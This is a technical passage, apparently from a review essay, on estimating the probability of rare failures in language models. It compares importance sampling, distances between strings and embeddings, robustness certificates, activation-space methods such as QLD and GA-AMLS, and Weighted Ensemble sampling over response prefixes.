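Both samplers score a string by the target token's logit rather than by how far that logit exceeds the other tokens' logits. The weights correct for this, but the samplers may spend many samples on strings where another token still has a higher logit than the target.

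ITGIS and MHIS also rely on a simple input distribution D. Wu and Hilton tested them on strings of 21 to 34 tokens, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. ITGIS cannot be defined without this independence. MHIS could do without it, but in ordinary text, replacing a token also changes the probability of every token after it, so each step would take more computation. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define D and adapting the methods to it.

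### A linear guess about a finite jump

Replacing token a with token b moves the embedding at that position from eₐ to e_b. The actual change in the target logit is M(e_b) − M(eₐ), but the gradient predicts

∇M(eₐ) · (e_b − eₐ).

A first-order estimate of how replacing a token changes the logit matches the actual change if the logit is linear along the path from one embedding to the other. Otherwise, the leading error grows with the square of the distance between the embeddings. That distance is fixed for any two tokens, so we can't reduce the error by taking a smaller step.

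A one-dimensional example shows how badly the gradient estimate can go wrong. Let the logit be M(e) = 2e − e², with the current token at 0 and two possible replacements at 1 and 3. The gradient at 0 is 2, so the estimated changes are +2 and +6, but the actual changes are +1 and −3. Choosing the replacement with the larger estimated gain would therefore lower the logit.

MHIS catches such mistakes because it runs the model on each suggested string before deciding whether to accept it. Poor suggestions slow the walk but do not change its long-run frequencies. ITGIS does not check individual replacements this way. Its weights are still correct, but if the scores are poor, its proposal will rarely produce a failure.

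ITGIS also loses most joint effects between tokens, because it averages each token's effect over the rest of the string. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) breaks a model's output down into *interactions*, the joint effects of groups of tokens. It found that interactions among many tokens were the most sensitive to changes in the prompt, and those among few tokens were the least. If rare failures depend on large groups of tokens, scores for individual tokens will describe them poorly.

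### Counting changed tokens

The simplest measure of nearness is the Hamming distance, which counts token replacements. Edit distance also counts insertions and deletions. To replace distance in standard normal space, either measure should predict how likely a string is and how the model responds to it.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, altered passages from Wikipedia and gave them to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They either replaced tokens with random ones or replaced words with synonyms. The table shows how improbable the altered text was under GPT-2, measured as the average −ln(probability) per token, and how much the model's output changed, measured as an edit distance from 0 to 1.

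| Share replaced | Improbability, random tokens | Improbability, synonyms | Output change, random tokens | Output change, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 3.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.81 | 4.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 8.57 | 5.43 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 10.24 | 6.07 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

At 5%, one token in 20 is replaced at random, so the rise of 0.89 per token is about 18 per replacement, and each replacement makes the passage about 50 million times less likely. The same calculation for synonyms gives a factor of a few hundred, though it is rougher because a word can contain several tokens. Both changes count as one replacement, so Hamming distance is a poor guide to probability in ordinary text. But in the earlier strings of a's and b's, every additional b divided the probability by nine.

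A model's response to changed input is more predictable on average than in individual cases. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, removed random words from 1,000 sentences and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted in 18 language models. The average curves were nearly the same, with a spread between models of 2.0%. When they changed random characters instead, the spread was 4.8%. Differences between models explained only 0.7% of the variation in the responses to missing words. Nearly all the rest came from the sentence and from which words were missing. An average curve thus does little to predict whether a particular replacement will cause a failure.

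Tao and colleagues also found that a small change to the text can alter several tokens. Changing one character can make the tokenizer split the whole word differently, and it altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for deleting a word. Yet for the same edit distance in tokens, word edits moved the model's internal representation about three times as far as character edits did.

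Two token sequences can differ when their text is identical. *Say Anything but This* (2026) uses the term "phantom edits" for cases where a model changes the tokens in its output but they still spell the same text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests whether models respond differently when the same string is split in different ways, including one character per token. Any change in the output must then come from the splitting. Counting differing tokens can therefore give a large distance between two prompts that look identical to a reader.

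### Closeness of embeddings

Embeddings offer a finer scale, because some tokens have vectors closer together than others. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) start by defining sensitivity as a limit in which the change to a token shrinks to zero. Since tokens allow no such limit, they replace each token with one of its nearest neighbours in embedding space, the smallest change available. They sample many responses to both the original and altered prompts and compare the meanings of the two sets. A token matters if the two sets differ by more than responses to the original prompt differ among themselves.

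The effect of replacing a token depends strongly on which token is replaced. In one illustration, a model giving legal advice was sensitive to a person's name, even though the name was irrelevant to the question. Inputs that are close in embedding space therefore do not necessarily produce similar responses. They also do not necessarily have similar probabilities under the distribution D, since a researcher can choose D without looking at the embeddings.

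Moving continuously through embedding space would avoid the jumps, but nearly all of that space is empty. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions. In a ball of any radius around one token, a point can be counted as close to a token if it lies within half that radius. Halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2⁷⁶⁸, so even if the ball contained every token in the vocabulary, the points close to any of them would fill less than 10⁻²²⁶ of it. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, also conclude from measurements of three models that most of the space is not near a token in any meaningful sense.

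The model still computes an answer at these empty points, and it can be a sensible one. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested models on embeddings partway between those of two words. The models treated a point between "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and whether they described it as meowing depended on its position along the line. When a model was asked to repeat a word that lay between "apples" and "bananas", its answer matched no other existing token. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports that small random changes to the embeddings barely affected the probabilities of most generated tokens, although a few positions were much more sensitive.

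The target logit can vary smoothly in embedding space, so a gradient search there can make progress. But the input distribution D gives zero probability to any point that does not correspond to a token sequence. Adding normal noise to the embeddings, as researchers do with image pixels, would give a well-defined failure probability, but for inputs that no user can type. Rounding a failure to the nearest tokens moves it a finite distance in embedding space, and the resulting string may be safe.

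### Whether token embeddings form a smooth surface

The tokens might still lie on a smooth surface within the larger space, which would at least give a search sensible directions to follow. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this for four open models. The null hypothesis is that the embeddings around a given token look like samples from a *manifold*, meaning a smooth surface without very sharp curves.

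The test counts the tokens within distance r of the chosen one. On a smooth surface of dimension d, the count grows roughly as rᵈ, so a log-log plot of the count against r is a straight line with slope d. A change in slope that is significant at the 10⁻³ level rejects the hypothesis. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser *fibre bundle* hypothesis, which allows the surface some thickness. A narrow strip, for example, looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. The slope can therefore fall as r grows without rejecting this looser hypothesis, but a significant rise rejects it.

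| Model | Tokens | Rejections, manifold | Rejections, fibre bundle, smaller radii | Rejections, fibre bundle, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for about 0.1% of the tokens in each model. Without a correction for the number of tests, a significance level of 10⁻³ would produce roughly the same share of rejections by chance. Robinson and colleagues write that their reported minimum p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, the smallest p-value for each model would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. For GPT2 it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is still below 0.002 after multiplying by the number of tokens. The same calculation gives a value below 0.01 for each of the other three models. Each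 vocabulary therefore very likely has at least one irregular spot, but the number of such spots is less certain.

A rejection means that the surface near that token either has a singular point, such as a sharp tip, or curves more than the test allows, without distinguishing between the two. The test also depends on an estimate of how far the smooth approximation should hold, which Robinson and colleagues made by inspecting plots. The other 99.9% of tokens may or may not have smooth surroundings, because the absence of a rejection is uninformative.

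A rejection also does not show that the model responds erratically to the token. Robinson and colleagues argue that it probably does, and prove that under certain conditions irregularities carry over to the output of a typical transformer. Based on the dimension estimates for smaller radii, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B meet these conditions, but GPT2 and Llemma7B do not. Robinson and colleagues leave experiments on how models respond to future work.

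For local search, the changing dimension may be a bigger problem than the rejections. Around a typical GPT2 token, the estimated dimension is 389 at smaller radii and 14 at larger ones, so the number of independent directions available to a search depends on its radius.

### Closeness in meaning

Similarity in meaning is only a partial guide to similarity in probability. It might still seem the most natural measure of nearness, because two prompts with the same meaning ought to get the same answer. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, synonyms lowered a passage's probability much less than random tokens did, and changed GPT-2's output less. But each synonym still lowered the probability by a factor of a few hundred, and two paraphrases can differ in many words.

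Models also respond to differences that do not affect meaning. *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example in which replacing one word with a synonym reverses a language model's judgement of whether a text is positive or negative. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how much accuracy falls when the wording changes in six sets of multiple-choice questions. All the models it tests are sensitive to rewording, and changes to surface form have the largest effect. Paraphrasing by another model may even make questions easier, possibly because it standardises the language.

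In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, nine of the ten dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) were more sensitive to added symbols, such as a second colon, than to changes in capitalisation, such as "Answer" to "ANSWER".

A search based on meaning would also need a way to measure meaning, usually another model. That model's errors would affect which strings count as neighbours.

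### Irregular boundaries between answers

*Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave six language models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, 128 labelled points in a prompt and asked them to label others. A straight line could separate the two classes, but every model produced a fragmented boundary, even when accuracy was high, so a small change in a point's coordinates could change the label the model gave it. The models are small by current standards, but the task was about as favourable to a smooth boundary as a text task can be.

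Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define the boundary for text in general as the set of prompts whose two most likely responses are equally probable. They measure how far a prompt is from such a tie by the squared difference between the two log-probabilities, which they estimate from a limited number of sampled responses.

The squared difference gives every prompt a useful margin, but not a limit-state surface. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, and an exact tie on any of them would be a coincidence, so the boundary may contain no prompts even where neighbouring prompts get different answers. Liang and colleagues plot smooth-looking landscapes by interpolating between the prompts they tested, so the shape between those prompts comes from the interpolation. Squaring also removes the sign of the difference, so the margin does not show which side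 of the boundary a prompt is on.

### Certificates for word substitution

A *robustness certificate* guarantees that no change of a given kind and size will alter a classifier's answer on a given input, which testing a sample of neighbours cannot do. Many certificates for text use *randomized smoothing*, which replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its answers on randomly altered copies of the input.

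*CluCERT* describes an earlier method that masks random words. Suppose each word is masked with probability ρ and someone substitutes r words. With probability ρʳ, all r are masked, and the classifier receives the same input as it would have without the substitutions. The substitutions can therefore change the winning answer's share of the vote by at most 1 − ρʳ. With ρ = 0.9 and a winning share of 95%, five substitutions leave the winner with at least 54%, so the certificate covers any five substitutions but not six, which could reduce the share to 48%.

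Other versions of smoothing cover different kinds of change. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that randomly replaces each word with one of its synonyms, counting the word itself as a synonym. If two words have the same set of synonyms, replacing one with the other has no effect on the vote. *CluCERT* adapts synonym smoothing to large language models, but it filters the input first, and its guarantee applies to the filtered text. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at random and gives certificates in edit distance. Because smoothing treats the model as a black box, it is easier to apply to large models than some older methods.

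A certificate around one prompt gives little information about the total failure probability. Five substitutions in a 20-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000, allow about 5 × 10²⁷ different strings, but these are less than one part in 10⁶⁶ of all strings of that length.

Certificates around many prompts can say more. Suppose the n tokens of a prompt are independent under D, and let r̄ be the average certified number of substitutions over prompts drawn from D. *McDiarmid's inequality*, a standard result about functions that change by at most 1 when one input changes, then gives

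p ≤ exp(−2r̄²/n),

where p is the failure probability of the smoothed classifier. This is a rare case in which a distance between strings does bound a probability. It works because r̄ is an average over typical prompts, so it limits how much of D's probability can lie in the failure set. The distance from a single central string does not.

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, using the bound to show that p is at most 10⁻⁹ requires an average certificate of 102 substitutions. With masking, a certificate that large requires hiding more than 99% of the tokens, so the classifier would have to give the right answer almost every time from about seven visible tokens.

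## Design points inside the model's activations

A token string can't be varied continuously, but a language model turns it into vectors before choosing the next token. One of these vectors, the *activation* at the last position of the final layer, determines which token has the highest logit. Vectors have lengths, directions and midpoints, so they provide much of the geometry that strings lack. Some methods therefore estimate how often a random activation falls in the region where the target token has the highest logit, without searching for strings.

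### The region where the target wins

The model's last step, the *unembedding*, has one vector wᵢ for each token i and computes that token's logit as the product wᵢ·v, where v is the final activation. The target t therefore wins exactly when

(wₜ − wᵢ)·v > 0 for every other token i.

Each inequality describes a half-space. In the small transformers that Wu and Hilton tested, v has 512 components and the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens, so the target's region is the intersection of 48,261 half-spaces in 512-dimensional space.

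Such a region is *convex*, meaning that if two activations make the target win, so does every point between them. A convex region has only one point nearest to a given centre, and standard optimisation methods can find it from any starting point. The search therefore doesn't risk ending at the wrong design point, as it could on the hyperbola and in Breitung's examples. This holds only for a single target token. If any of 100 tokens counts as failure, there are 100 regions, each with its own nearest point. A failure that depends on several output tokens does not correspond to a region in the space of a single activation.

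### Whitening

Distances between raw activations are a poor guide to probability. Parulekar and Liu measured the variance of each activation dimension in models with one, two and four layers, and found a few "outlier dimensions" whose variance is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Relative to the usual variation, a step of length 1 may be trivial in an outlier dimension and enormous in another dimension.

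*Whitening* is a change of coordinates that removes both the differences in scale and the correlations between components. One estimates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ from a sample of activations, chooses a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, and computes

u = A⁻¹(v − μ).

The components of u are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, if two uncorrelated activation components have standard deviations of 100 and 0.1, whitening subtracts their means and divides the first by 100 and the second by 0.1. Several matrices A satisfy the condition, but switching between them only rotates or reflects u, so its length stays the same.

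When engineers whiten loads and strengths that are jointly normal, they get exactly standard normal variables. Activations are not normal, and whitening doesn't make them normal. The whitened components can have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, and they can depend on one another even though they are uncorrelated. The target's region is still convex with flat sides after whitening.

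### The shortest accepting vector

Wu and Hilton's *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) estimates probabilities from activations. It begins by choosing a direction in whitened space. According to *Low probability estimation in language models*, the Alignment Research Center's post summarising the work, this is the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target.

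This vector is a design point. Let g(u) again be the highest logit among the other tokens minus the target's. QLD's vector solves

minimise ‖u‖² subject to g(u) ≤ 0,

while the design point solves the same problem with g(u) = 0. The solutions coincide as long as the origin, which represents the average activation, lies outside the target's region. If g were negative at the shortest vector, one could shrink the vector slightly and the target would still win, so it would not have been the shortest. It must therefore lie on the boundary g = 0.

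ARC does not use the engineers' term, so the identification is an inference from the two definitions. ARC also describes the vector as the most likely activation, under a normal distribution, given that the model outputs the target, which is what engineers mean by the most probable failure point.

If whitened activations were standard normal, convexity would also ensure that FORM never underestimates the probability. The plane through the tip of the shortest accepting vector, perpendicular to that vector, has the entire accepting region on its far side. If the vector has length β, the true probability is therefore at most Φ(−β), which is FORM's estimate. For example, if the target wins when u₁ ≥ 4 and u₂ ≥ 4, the nearest point is (4, 4), at distance 5.66. FORM gives 7.7 × 10⁻⁹, while the true probability is Φ(−4)², or 1.0 × 10⁻⁹. When thousands of inequalities matter, the region can be far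 narrower than a half-space, and FORM can overestimate by much more.

QLD uses only the direction of the design point and takes everything else from real activations. This is sensible in 512 dimensions because a design point there doesn't look like a typical sample.

### Four billion samples from 65,536

With the direction chosen, the method is short:

1. Run the model on n strings from the distribution D, record the final activations and whiten them.
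2. Find the shortest accepting vector and scale it to length 1. Call the result d.
3. Split each whitened activation into a part a along d and a remainder b perpendicular to d.
4. Add every a to every b, and report the share of these n² sums for which the target wins.

With n = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 strings, there are 2³² sums, or about 4.3 billion, and the smallest nonzero estimate falls from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The computer can count the sums that satisfy the inequalities without building all these vectors. For a given b, each inequality sets a lower or an upper limit on the coordinate along d, so the allowed values form an interval. Once the n values of that coordinate are sorted, a quick search counts how many fall inside. The work therefore grows roughly in proportion to n.

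The recombination is valid only if a and b are independent, and whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose the target wins when a and b both take an extreme positive value, and each does so on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the target wins with probability 10⁻⁸. If unusual inputs instead push either a or b to an extreme, positive or negative, but never both, the probability is zero. If unusual inputs always push both to an extreme, with independent signs, it is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The symmetry of the signs makes a and b uncorrelated in both of these last two cases, so QLD cannot use the correlation to distinguish them. More samples don't help, because they reduce only the random error.

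According to ARC, QLD also needs a and b to contribute roughly equally to the outcome. The example with u₁ ≥ 4 and u₂ ≥ 4 shows why. With a split along the u₁ axis, about two of 65,536 normal samples have a large enough u₁ and about two have a large enough u₂, so about four of the 4.3 billion sums succeed. This gives the correct 10⁻⁹ on average, with a relative error of about 110%. The same number of independent samples would give 48%, so recombined samples are less informative than independent ones. With a split along the direction of the shortest vector, QLD would nearly always return zero, because every accepted point has a coordinate of at least 5.66 in that direction, and the chance that even one of the 65,536 samples does is about 0.05%.

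For any convex region, QLD can also return a positive estimate only if at least one real activation has a coordinate of β or more along d. If activations are normal and n = 65,536, β must be about 4 or less. ARC settled on the shortest vector after trying various candidate directions. Parulekar and Liu report that QLD avoids zero estimates on the same test problems. Some real activations must therefore reach β along d, either because β is small and the rarity comes mostly from b, or because the tails are heavy.

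Heavy tails cause a separate error. QLD pairs each a with all 65,536 remainders, so one activation with a very large a can raise the estimate by as much as 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, even if such an a never occurs with the remainders that make the target win. Parulekar and Liu observe that QLD mostly overestimates rare events, and attribute this to dependence and heavy tails that remain after whitening. They also fixed a bug in QLD's public code, in which the search for the shortest accepting vector treated some satisfied inequalities near the boundary as violated.

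### A one-dimensional baseline

*Gaussian Logit Difference* is a much cruder method, which Wu and Hilton included for comparison. It records the target's logit minus the highest logit on each sampled input, computes the mean and standard deviation of that difference, and treats it as normally distributed. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, the target needs a deviation of six standard deviations, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁹. (In practice they used a slightly different formula, based on the normal density.)

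Before Hasofer and Lind, engineers defined the reliability index as the mean of a limit-state function divided by its standard deviation. This definition relies only on the assumption that a normal distribution fitted to ordinary inputs is still accurate six standard deviations out, and uses no geometry.

This baseline and QLD need only samples from D, not a formula for it, so unlike ITGIS and MHIS in their present form, they could in principle handle ordinary prompts or real users' messages.

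### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu replaced recombination with splitting. Their method, *Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (GA-AMLS), moves a population of activations towards the target's region in stages. It scores each activation by the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the region begins where the score reaches 0.

The method works with the activation just before the final LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales each activation to a fixed mean and variance. Real activations lie on a curved surface after LayerNorm, and a random move would take them off it. Working with the earlier activation lets the method move freely and apply LayerNorm when computing the score.

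The method also needs a probability distribution for activations, which Parulekar and Liu call the prior. They whiten 65,536 activations from the input distribution and model each whitened component as an independent Student-*t* variable with five degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavy tails, so the variable exceeds 6 with a probability of about 0.09%, compared with one in a billion for a standard normal variable.

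The algorithm starts with 2,000 real activations. It sets the first threshold at the score that 60% of them fall below, discards those, and copies survivors at random until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each one 900 times to make the copies different. A proposed move is

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h)·ξ,

where π is the prior's density, h is a step size and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. This is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA. The gradient belongs to the prior, not to the score, so it pulls activations back towards typical values and not towards the target. Progress comes from the thresholds. The algorithm rejects any move that falls below the current one, and accepts the others with the usual Metropolis–Hastings probability. It adjusts h during the first 126 moves to accept about 57% of proposals, then keeps it fixed.

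The thresholds rise until they reach 0, and the estimate is the product of the surviving shares, as in other forms of splitting. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ is the product of 22 factors of 0.4 and a last factor of 0.57. Reaching it takes about 40 million proposed moves, but each move requires running only the model's last step. Even so, GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target.

### How much depends on the prior

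If the moves explore each stage perfectly, GA-AMLS gives an unbiased estimate of the target region's probability under the fitted prior. This can differ from the region's probability under D.

Parulekar and Liu chose the prior and the type of move using targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which ordinary sampling can check. The median error score was 5.12 times as high with a normal prior as with the Student-t prior. Replacing MALA with moves that ignore the gradient made the median error score 2.10 times as high, even though those runs made twice as many moves.

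Some of the final estimates were still far too low. Insufficient movement does not seem to explain this, since acceptance rates stayed near 57% even in the bad runs. In the runs examined, scores became nearly unrelated to their earlier values after 9 to 13 moves out of 900. Five repeated runs on the same target also agreed closely. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in the error, so the errors depend on the target and running the method again will not remove them.

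That points to the prior. Parulekar and Liu varied its degrees of freedom for 12 targets on each of three input distributions, and counted estimates at least 1,000 times too low. On two of the distributions the choice made little difference. On strings of random hexadecimal characters it made a large one:

| Degrees of freedom | Variance of each component at scale 1 | Targets at least 1,000 times too low |
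|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 of 12 |
| 5 (used in the main tests) | 1.67 | 1 of 12 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 6 of 12 |
| Infinite (normal) | 1 | 11 of 12 |

They conclude that heavy tails are essential for reaching rare regions. The middle column suggests that the width of the priors could explain the result instead. Their printed algorithm gives each component a scale of 1, and a Student-t variable with that scale has a variance above 1, while whitened activations have a variance of exactly 1. If all four versions used the same scale, the priors with heavier tails were also wider. In a direction that mixes many independent components, the individual tails largely average out, but the extra width remains. For a flat boundary at distance 6, raising the variance from 1 to 1.67 raises the probability of landing beyond it from 10⁻⁹ to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The test does not separate the effect of the tails from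 the effect of the width.

Parulekar and Liu also tried a prior in which all components tend to be extreme together, which eliminated the one remaining bad estimate on the hexadecimal strings. One target is weak evidence, but the result fits their view that treating the components as independent is a real limitation. GA-AMLS therefore still makes the same assumption as QLD. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, but argue that their version is at least "explicit, tunable, and replaceable".

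### Activations that no string produces

A more basic problem is that only finitely many activations can occur, because there are finitely many strings of a given length. Even with a better prior, a fitted distribution spreads probability over the whole space, so it may assign positive probability to a region that contains no reachable activation.

For the earlier 20-token strings of a's and b's, let the activation be a single number, the count of b's. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance assigns a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to the interval from 8.2 to 8.8, but no string has a count in that interval. The normal distribution can also underestimate probabilities. It assigns 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ to a count of 8 or more, which is about 100 times too low.

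Nearly every point in 512 dimensions is far from a reachable one, as in embedding space. The shortest strings in Wu and Hilton's tests have 21 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁸ strings. By information theory, however that many points are placed, a draw from a 512-dimensional standard normal distribution would be at a root-mean-square distance of at least 14.5 from the nearest one. For strings of 34 tokens, the longest in the tests, this lower bound is 11.

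A continuous fit can still give useful estimates as long as the region contains many reachable points and the fit gives them about the right total probability. For example, the number of heads in 100 coin flips is always whole, yet a normal curve gives a good approximation to the chance of 60 or more. The risk of error is greatest for the rarest targets, whose regions may contain few reachable points or none.

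Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last position. For any two prompts, the squared distance between these activations is a smooth function of the model's parameters that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. They show that it isn't zero everywhere, so a randomly initialised model has zero probability of a collision, where both prompts produce the same activation. They also show that training by gradient descent keeps this probability at zero. When they compared about five billion pairs of prompts in several models, they found no collisions.

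The proof assumes infinitely precise numbers. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations and found no collisions at 8 bits and a small number at 4 bits. As prompts got longer, the activations for the hardest pairs of prompts to tell apart also moved closer together, relative to the number of tokens in which the prompts differed.

If no two prompts share an activation, the target's region contains exactly as many reachable activations as there are failing strings, so moving into activation space does not reduce the number of cases. The result also does not show whether a given point in the space is the activation of any prompt.

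Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, study *steering*, the practice of adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly, because prompts can produce only a countable set of activations. The same argument applies to GA-AMLS, whose moves add continuous random noise. They leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones, which matters more for estimating probabilities than whether they match exactly.

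There is also no practical way to check a sampled activation. Nikolaou and colleagues have an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly by testing tokens one position at a time, but it needs the activations at every position, and QLD and GA-AMLS produce only the activation at the last position. Recovering the prompt from that alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

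### What the methods' authors reply

Parulekar and Liu accept the objection. They fit the prior to activations from real inputs, which should keep samples close to activations that actually occur, but they call the remaining gap a fundamental limitation of all such methods, including QLD. They recommend treating the estimates as diagnostic evidence and checking them against searches through real inputs.

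ARC argues that the purpose of the approach is to estimate probabilities without finding examples. It gives the example of a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, so importance sampling is useless, but treating the output as random easily gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that code's probability.

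In this example, the estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is the average probability over all codes, and it is wrong for each one. If there are only 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely inputs, almost every code has a true probability of zero, and the few that occur have a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The estimate is still the best figure for someone who cannot compute more about the hash. It is reasonable for comparing risks under limited knowledge, but it cannot establish that a particular failure is possible.

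ARC also argues that an estimate based on activations might let developers train a model to have a lower failure probability without finding any failing inputs. With importance sampling, they would have to find such inputs and train on them. ARC notes a similarity to *latent adversarial training*, which trains a model to behave well on perturbed activations. That technique implicitly models activations as real ones plus normally distributed noise. If no prompt can produce the perturbed activations, some of the training goes into preventing failures that can't occur.

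The existing tests cannot show how often this happens. Every target in Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which Parulekar and Liu also used, had appeared at least a few times in 2³² random samples, so its region contained reachable activations. Nobody has run these estimators on targets known to be impossible. GA-AMLS would probably fail such a test, because its prior gives positive probability to every region with any volume. Parulekar and Liu recommend searching for a failing string, which proves that the region is reachable if one is found, but importance sampling can also use the strings that a successful search finds. When the search fails, the activation estimate may be the only one available, and there is no string to confirm it.

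## Prefixes as a measure of progress towards failure

Methods based on activations may count points that no string produces. Other methods use only real token sequences and rely on the order in which a model writes them. A response grows one token at a time, and each new token makes failure more or less likely. The chance of failure given the tokens so far can therefore measure progress towards failure, without a distance between strings.

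### The value of a prefix

Suppose the prompt is fixed and the software draws each token of the response at random. The *prefix value* v(s) is the probability that a response beginning with the tokens s will end in failure. For a complete response it is 1 if the response fails and 0 if it doesn't. For anything shorter, it is the average of the values one token later:

v(s) = Σ P(u | s) · v(su), summed over every token u in the vocabulary,

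where P(u | s) is the model's probability of choosing u next, and su is the prefix with u added.

This definition needs no gradient or particular ordering of the vocabulary, and it works when failure is a yes-or-no outcome. Unlike the most likely failing string, it also reflects how many ways there are to fail. In the earlier example with strings of a's and b's, "at least eight b's" and "b in each of the first eight places" had the same most likely failing string, but their prefix values differ from the start. For "at least eight b's", the value begins at 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, then rises to 1.7 × 10⁻³ if the first token is b or falls to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ if it is a. For "b in each of the first eight places", the value begins at 1.0 × 10⁻⁸, and failure becomes impossible if the first token is a.

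If the values were known, one sample would be enough to find the failure probability. For example, a response might have two tokens. The first is a, b or c, and the response fails if the second is x.

| First token | Probability | Value (chance that x follows) | Probability × value | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 13% |
| b | 0.098 | 0.05 | 0.0049 | 70% |
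| c | 0.002 | 0.6 | 0.0012 | 17% |

The value of the empty prefix is the sum of the products, 0.007. Now let a sampler choose each token with probability

q(u | s) = P(u | s) · v(su) / v(s).

The sampler starts with b in 70% of samples, with c in 17% and with a in 13%, and always continues with x. The importance weight of the response bx is its true probability divided by its probability under the sampler, or 0.0049/0.7 = 0.007. The responses ax and cx have the same weight, so the estimate has zero variance. The same is true for any tree, because when the factors q(u | s) are multiplied along a failing response, the intermediate values cancel and leave the response's true probability divided by p.

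### Why a method needs both probability and value

The most probable first token in the table is a, and the most dangerous is c, but most failures begin with b. Sampling by probability alone is plain sampling, which needs 143 responses on average to find one failure. If tokens were chosen by value alone, c would be chosen 92% of the time. The estimate would still be right on average, but in 44% of runs with ten samples, every sample would begin with c and the estimate would be 0.0013, less than a fifth of the true figure.

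The difficulty is that the value of the empty prefix is the unknown probability p, but approximate values can still be useful. The sampler's choices depend only on the ratios between values, so their scale doesn't matter. Importance weights correct for errors in the ratios, provided that every failing response has some chance of being drawn. The sampler for unreliable networks approximated each value by the probability of the most probable cut. Language models have no such shortcut, so researchers have tried several other approximations.

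### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists have used since 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. It never changes the model's probabilities. It only decides which partial responses deserve more continuations:

1. Start N copies of the empty response, called walkers, each with weight 1/N.
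2. Let the original model extend every walker to the next checkpoint, a set number of tokens later.
3. Sort the walkers into bins, which should hold prefixes with similar chances of failure.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of walkers. Draw a bin's new walkers from its old ones in proportion to their weights, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

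With 3,000 walkers on the small tree above, about 2,700 would begin with a, 294 with b and 6 with c. If each first token has its own bin, step 4 leaves 1,000 walkers in each. It discards many of the a walkers and copies each c walker more than 150 times, reducing the weight of each copy to 0.000002. On average, 1 of the a walkers, 50 of the b walkers and 600 of the c walkers then fail, and their weights add up to 0.007.

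The estimate is right on average for any choice of bins. The proof multiplies each walker's weight by its prefix value, which the algorithm never has to compute, and adds up the products. At the start, every walker is the empty prefix, so the sum is p. Extending the walkers leaves the sum unchanged on average because of the recursion. Redrawing them within a bin also leaves it unchanged on average, because each walker's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. At the end, every prefix value is 1 or 0, so the sum is the estimate.

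The bins do affect the variance. Redrawing the walkers in a bin adds

W² · V / n,

where W is the bin's total weight, n is its new number of walkers, and V is the variance of the prefix values inside it. If every prefix in a bin has the same value, V is zero. Good bins therefore only need to group prefixes of similar value, without estimating what that value is.

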